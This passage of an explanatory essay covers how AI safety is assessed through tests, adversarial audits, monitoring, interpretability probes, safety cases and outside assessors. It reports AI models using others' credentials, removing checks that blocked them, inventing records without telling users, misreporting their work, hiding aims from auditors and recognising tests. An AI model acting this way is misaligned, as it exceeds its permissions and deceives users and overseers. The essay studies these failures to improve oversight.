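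Small failures can help testers estimate the rate of serious ones if both have the same cause. Suppose a flaw produces 1,000 minor failures for every serious one. If testers see no minor failures in 3,000 tests, the rule of three puts the rate of minor failures below about 1 in 1,000, so the rate of serious ones is below about 1 in a million. They would need three million tests to show this if they looked only for serious failures. The same reasoning is part of the case for expecting fewer deaths from Waymo's cars.

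The saving depends on knowing the ratio of 1,000 to 1. A system that misbehaved only when it had a lot to gain might produce no minor failures at all. Developers can also remove the warning by training away the minor failures without fixing their cause. Minor failures may also exaggerate the danger, since, as Carlsmith points out, a model that lies or cheats on its tasks would not necessarily try to take over the world if it could.

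Companies sometimes act on such warnings. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. These failures were common enough for ordinary tests to reveal them. Testers may also misjudge which situations are safe. In 2026 some tests harmed outside systems, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the pressure on OpenAI that followed.

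### Searching for rare failures

If a model fails in 1 conversation in 10 million, testers who pick conversations at random will probably never see a failure. In an adversarial audit, testers search for failures on purpose. In December 2026, OpenAI described how it does this with AI agents that can use a large amount of computing power. An auditor agent gives the model a task, observes the response, changes the task or its setting, and tries again. Such audits have found models using other people's credentials to complete a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. Once the researchers confirm a finding, they build a fixed test from it to compare models.

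An audit can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. Suppose an auditor tries 50,000 versions of a bookkeeping task and the model invents records in 20 of them. The rate in real tasks could be very different from 1 in 2,500, because the auditor chose each new version for seeming likely to cause a failure. The situation that triggers the failure might arise in 1 real task in 100 or 1 in a million. To correct for this, as with the extra conversations about explosives, testers would have to describe the situation in general terms, such as a missing file and a user who expects a complete report, and count how often it occurs in a random sample of real work.

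Audits are especially useful for failures that must not happen even once, because whether such a failure can happen matters more than how often it does. But it is hard to say how reassuring a clean audit is. The rule of three doesn't apply, since the cases were not a random sample, and an unimaginative auditor could run a million cases without trying the one that triggers the failure.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about what researchers can learn from behaviour alone. Experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited by ethics. With an AI model, researchers can run thousands of versions of one situation, changing a single detail each time, and repeat the tests after every change in training. He expects some models to undergo far more behavioural study than people trusted with important jobs. A theory that correctly predicted surprising behaviour in new, safe situations would give researchers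 some reason to believe its predictions about dangerous ones. A long list of good results without such a theory would be much weaker support.

### Watching a system in use

Even a perfect test before release can't show how the system or its surroundings will change afterwards. A company can limit the damage by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. Researchers train and test a model in isolated environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally the public gets it. The company requires a safety review before each new stage. It has applied a similar idea to training. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks.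 Meanwhile, it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how its models behave. That evidence is useful only to the extent that a small run resembles a large one.

Staged release, in which a company first gives a new model to a small share of users, can reduce the number of people harmed by a failure that tests missed. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and fails dangerously in 1 in 10 million, and the company needs five days after the first failure to notice it and withdraw the model. If everyone gets the model at once, there will be about 10 failures a day, and about 50 before the company withdraws it. If only 1 per cent of users get it, there will be one failure every ten days on average, so the company can expect the first failure and perhaps one more. It would have to wait about 30 days for a 95 per cent chance of seeing any. Staged release does not prevent the first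 failure, so it does not protect against failures that are unacceptable even once.

Monitoring can reveal failures that no tester thought of. For instance, OpenAI discovered that an agent had switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include automatic notices, a misunderstanding that a tester might easily have failed to anticipate.

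Monitoring results depend on who is using the system. Records of use inside OpenAI reflect how its researchers work, so they may be a poor guide to how a model will behave in an accounts department. Two models are also hard to compare if people give them different tasks. If a safeguard blocks an action, researchers don't learn what the model would have done next. Monitors can also miss failures.

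Comparing what two monitors find gives an estimate of how many failures both miss. Suppose that one monitor correctly finds 40 failures in a month's records and another finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The first monitor found 24 of the second one's 30, or 80 per cent. If it also found 80 per cent of all failures, there were 40 / 0.8 = 50 in total. The two monitors together found 46, so they missed about 4. Ecologists use this method to count fish in a lake. It assumes that the monitors miss failures independently, which turned out to be wrong for separately written versions of a program. If both monitors tend to miss the same kind of failure, the estimate will be too low, possibly far too low.

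### Looking inside the model

None of these methods can distinguish between two systems that always behave the same when anyone is watching. Interpretability might, because it offers evidence from a model's internal computations. A million passed tests left the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of chatbot A, which never gives dangerous advice, over chatbot B, which gives it only outside tests. Now suppose the tester has an interpretability tool that would raise an alarm for 80 per cent of systems like B and for 5 per cent of systems like A. If it stays silent, the odds become

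9 × 0.95 / 0.20 ≈ 43 to 1

If the tool would catch only 30 per cent of systems like B, a clean result raises the odds to just 12 to 1. So she needs to know what share the tool catches, but she can't measure that on real cases of B because she doesn't know which systems those are. Researchers therefore have to plant faults in models and see whether others can find them.

By the time Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case for interpretability in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the company had tested whether teams could find a hidden aim in a model. Researchers had trained the model to exploit known errors in the programs that score replies during training. Three of four teams found the aim. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions. The successful teams also searched the training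 data and tested the model's behaviour, so the result doesn't show what interpretability could have done alone.

Amodei compared the interpretability tools he hoped for to a brain scan. He argued that developers would struggle to find conclusive evidence of deception in an opaque model, because a deceptive model would avoid showing it. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

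In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published an essay arguing that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. The available tools explain only part of what happens in a network. Researchers who find signs of deception may have learned something important, but if they find none, there may still be deception in the part they cannot explain. Nanda regarded behavioural tests as unreliable too, and recommended using interpretability as one safeguard among several.

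Carlsmith mentions deeper obstacles. A system more capable than people may use concepts that people can't grasp, and some of what a network does may have no explanation much shorter than the network itself. Karnofsky raises the possibility that a system could arrange its internal processes so as to mislead researchers, though he thinks this would be considerably harder than misleading them by its behaviour. (He discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic, whose research he cites.)

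The most practical results since then come from a simple kind of tool called a probe. Researchers collect examples of text that do and don't contain what they are looking for, such as a request for help with hacking. They record the model's internal numbers as it reads each example, and find a weighted sum of these numbers that is high for one group and low for the other. Calculating the same sum for new text then takes very little computation. In January 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda reported that probes had helped detect misuse of the company's Gemini models. But probes of the existing designs, trained on short texts, did badly on long ones, so the team had to design new probes. OpenAI also uses tools of this general kind. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token, or piece of a word, the model produces,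 and passes possible problems to automated investigators.

A probe is itself a tested system that may fail when conditions change, as the difficulty with long texts shows. It also needs examples to learn from, and while researchers have plenty of examples of people asking for help with hacking, they mostly have to stage examples of a model secretly deceiving someone. Researchers experimenting on Claude Sonnet 4.5 weakened the model's internal signs that it was being tested, and showed that knowledge of a model's internals can correct a misleading test result. So far, though, these successes support Nanda's view of interpretability as one useful source of evidence more than Amodei's hope for a reliable detector of most problems.

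Carlsmith also considers ways to reduce opacity other than making networks easier to read. One is to build an agent from several opaque models that exchange their work in a form people can follow. Each model would remain as opaque as before, but people could at least check what passes between them. Another is to replace today's networks with a different technology that is easier to understand.

### Putting the evidence together

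A developer with test scores, audit findings, monitoring records and probe results still has to explain what this evidence shows as a whole. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the safety case, a document that engineers in safety-critical industries have used for this purpose. It presents a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. The argument breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

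A small example comes from four claims that the testing organisation Apollo Research is examining at OpenAI. They concern subversion, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) defines as a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the mechanisms that control them. Suppose a company wants to argue that a model used by its staff does not do this.

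| Claim | Possible evidence | How the claim could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A review of training tasks and scores | Reviewers missed a task that did |
| Strong tests do not provoke it | Audits and fixed tests | The model recognised the tests |
| It has not happened in internal use | Monitoring records | The monitors missed it |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it | Trials with planted examples | Real cases look different |

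The last claim determines how much the third is worth. If staff have given the model 30,000 tasks and the monitors have seen no attempts, the rule of three suggests a limit of 1 in 10,000. But that assumes that the monitors notice every attempt. If they notice a share d, the limit is

3 / (30,000 × d)

With d at 90 per cent, this comes to about 1 in 9,000, which is hardly worse. With d at 10 per cent, it is 1 in 1,000. Readers of the safety case can see which number to question. That would be harder if the company had published only a list of good results.

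The structure also shows how doubts combine. If an argument needs all four of its claims and each has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 20 per cent. When either of two such claims would be enough by itself, the chance that both are false is 0.25 per cent if they fail independently. It can be as high as 5 per cent if they don't, for example because the model recognised the tests and also hid its reasoning.

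OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unforeseen complications. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of the finished model. Under the guidelines, developers would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds at which this would block further training.

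OpenAI's training safety guidelines give people reasons to look for flaws in the safety case, the argument that a training run is safe. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must write a dissent that challenges the safety case and assesses the risk separately, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the claims, and the company must publish its findings after a serious incident. Thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants a model's attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if something stopped it. That seems sensible, because otherwise a company would discard small failures that can warn of larger ones.

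Aviation regulators can rely partly on how people wrote and checked the software, but nobody wrote the weights of a neural network. A safety case for an AI model therefore has to rely more on the model's behaviour, and the people writing the case can leave out a danger they have not thought of.

Nobody has settled who should decide whether a safety case is good enough. In December, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first level, they want the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because the company has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments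 would play.

### Outside assessors

A company that writes a safety case for its own model has a stake in the answer, and Hardwig would accept that as a reason not to defer to it. Outside assessors can help if they can see enough. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside groups early versions of previous models to test, some with fewer safeguards, and letting several groups read the models' reasoning. But in Anthropic's experiment, the one team that failed to find the model's hidden aim could only question the model, so access to the model alone may not be enough.

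On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will work with its internal systems. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, though ITPro reports that Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers.

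Critics compared these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees help assessors find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, said the company had overpromised in September and now wanted to abandon the promise quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

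The assessors are also limited in what they may see and publish. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated has so much say over it. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. Thezvi adds that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, though he considers the agreements a worthwhile start.

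Who picks the cases partly determines how much these limits weaken the evidence. If a company chooses which records an assessor sees, they may be as unrepresentative as the top 100 letters from a tray. METR may set its own priorities within the one training run it is assessing, and may sample the model's work and the monitoring records. Its findings about that run could therefore be quite strong, but they would not show what happened in other runs.

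Readers also need to know whether the published part of a report fairly represents the whole. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that apart from noted exceptions, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers had less information about an exercise in the summer, in which METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose what the company had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the assessors had not verified this. Apollo's terms are better for disclosure,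 because if OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Even assessors with full access would have more material than they could read. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated a security incident at OpenAI in July had six days on site. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. They were relying on one set of opaque systems to find out what another had done. Assessors can at least check a random sample of the agents' conclusions by hand, as the engineers in the sorting office did with the letters.
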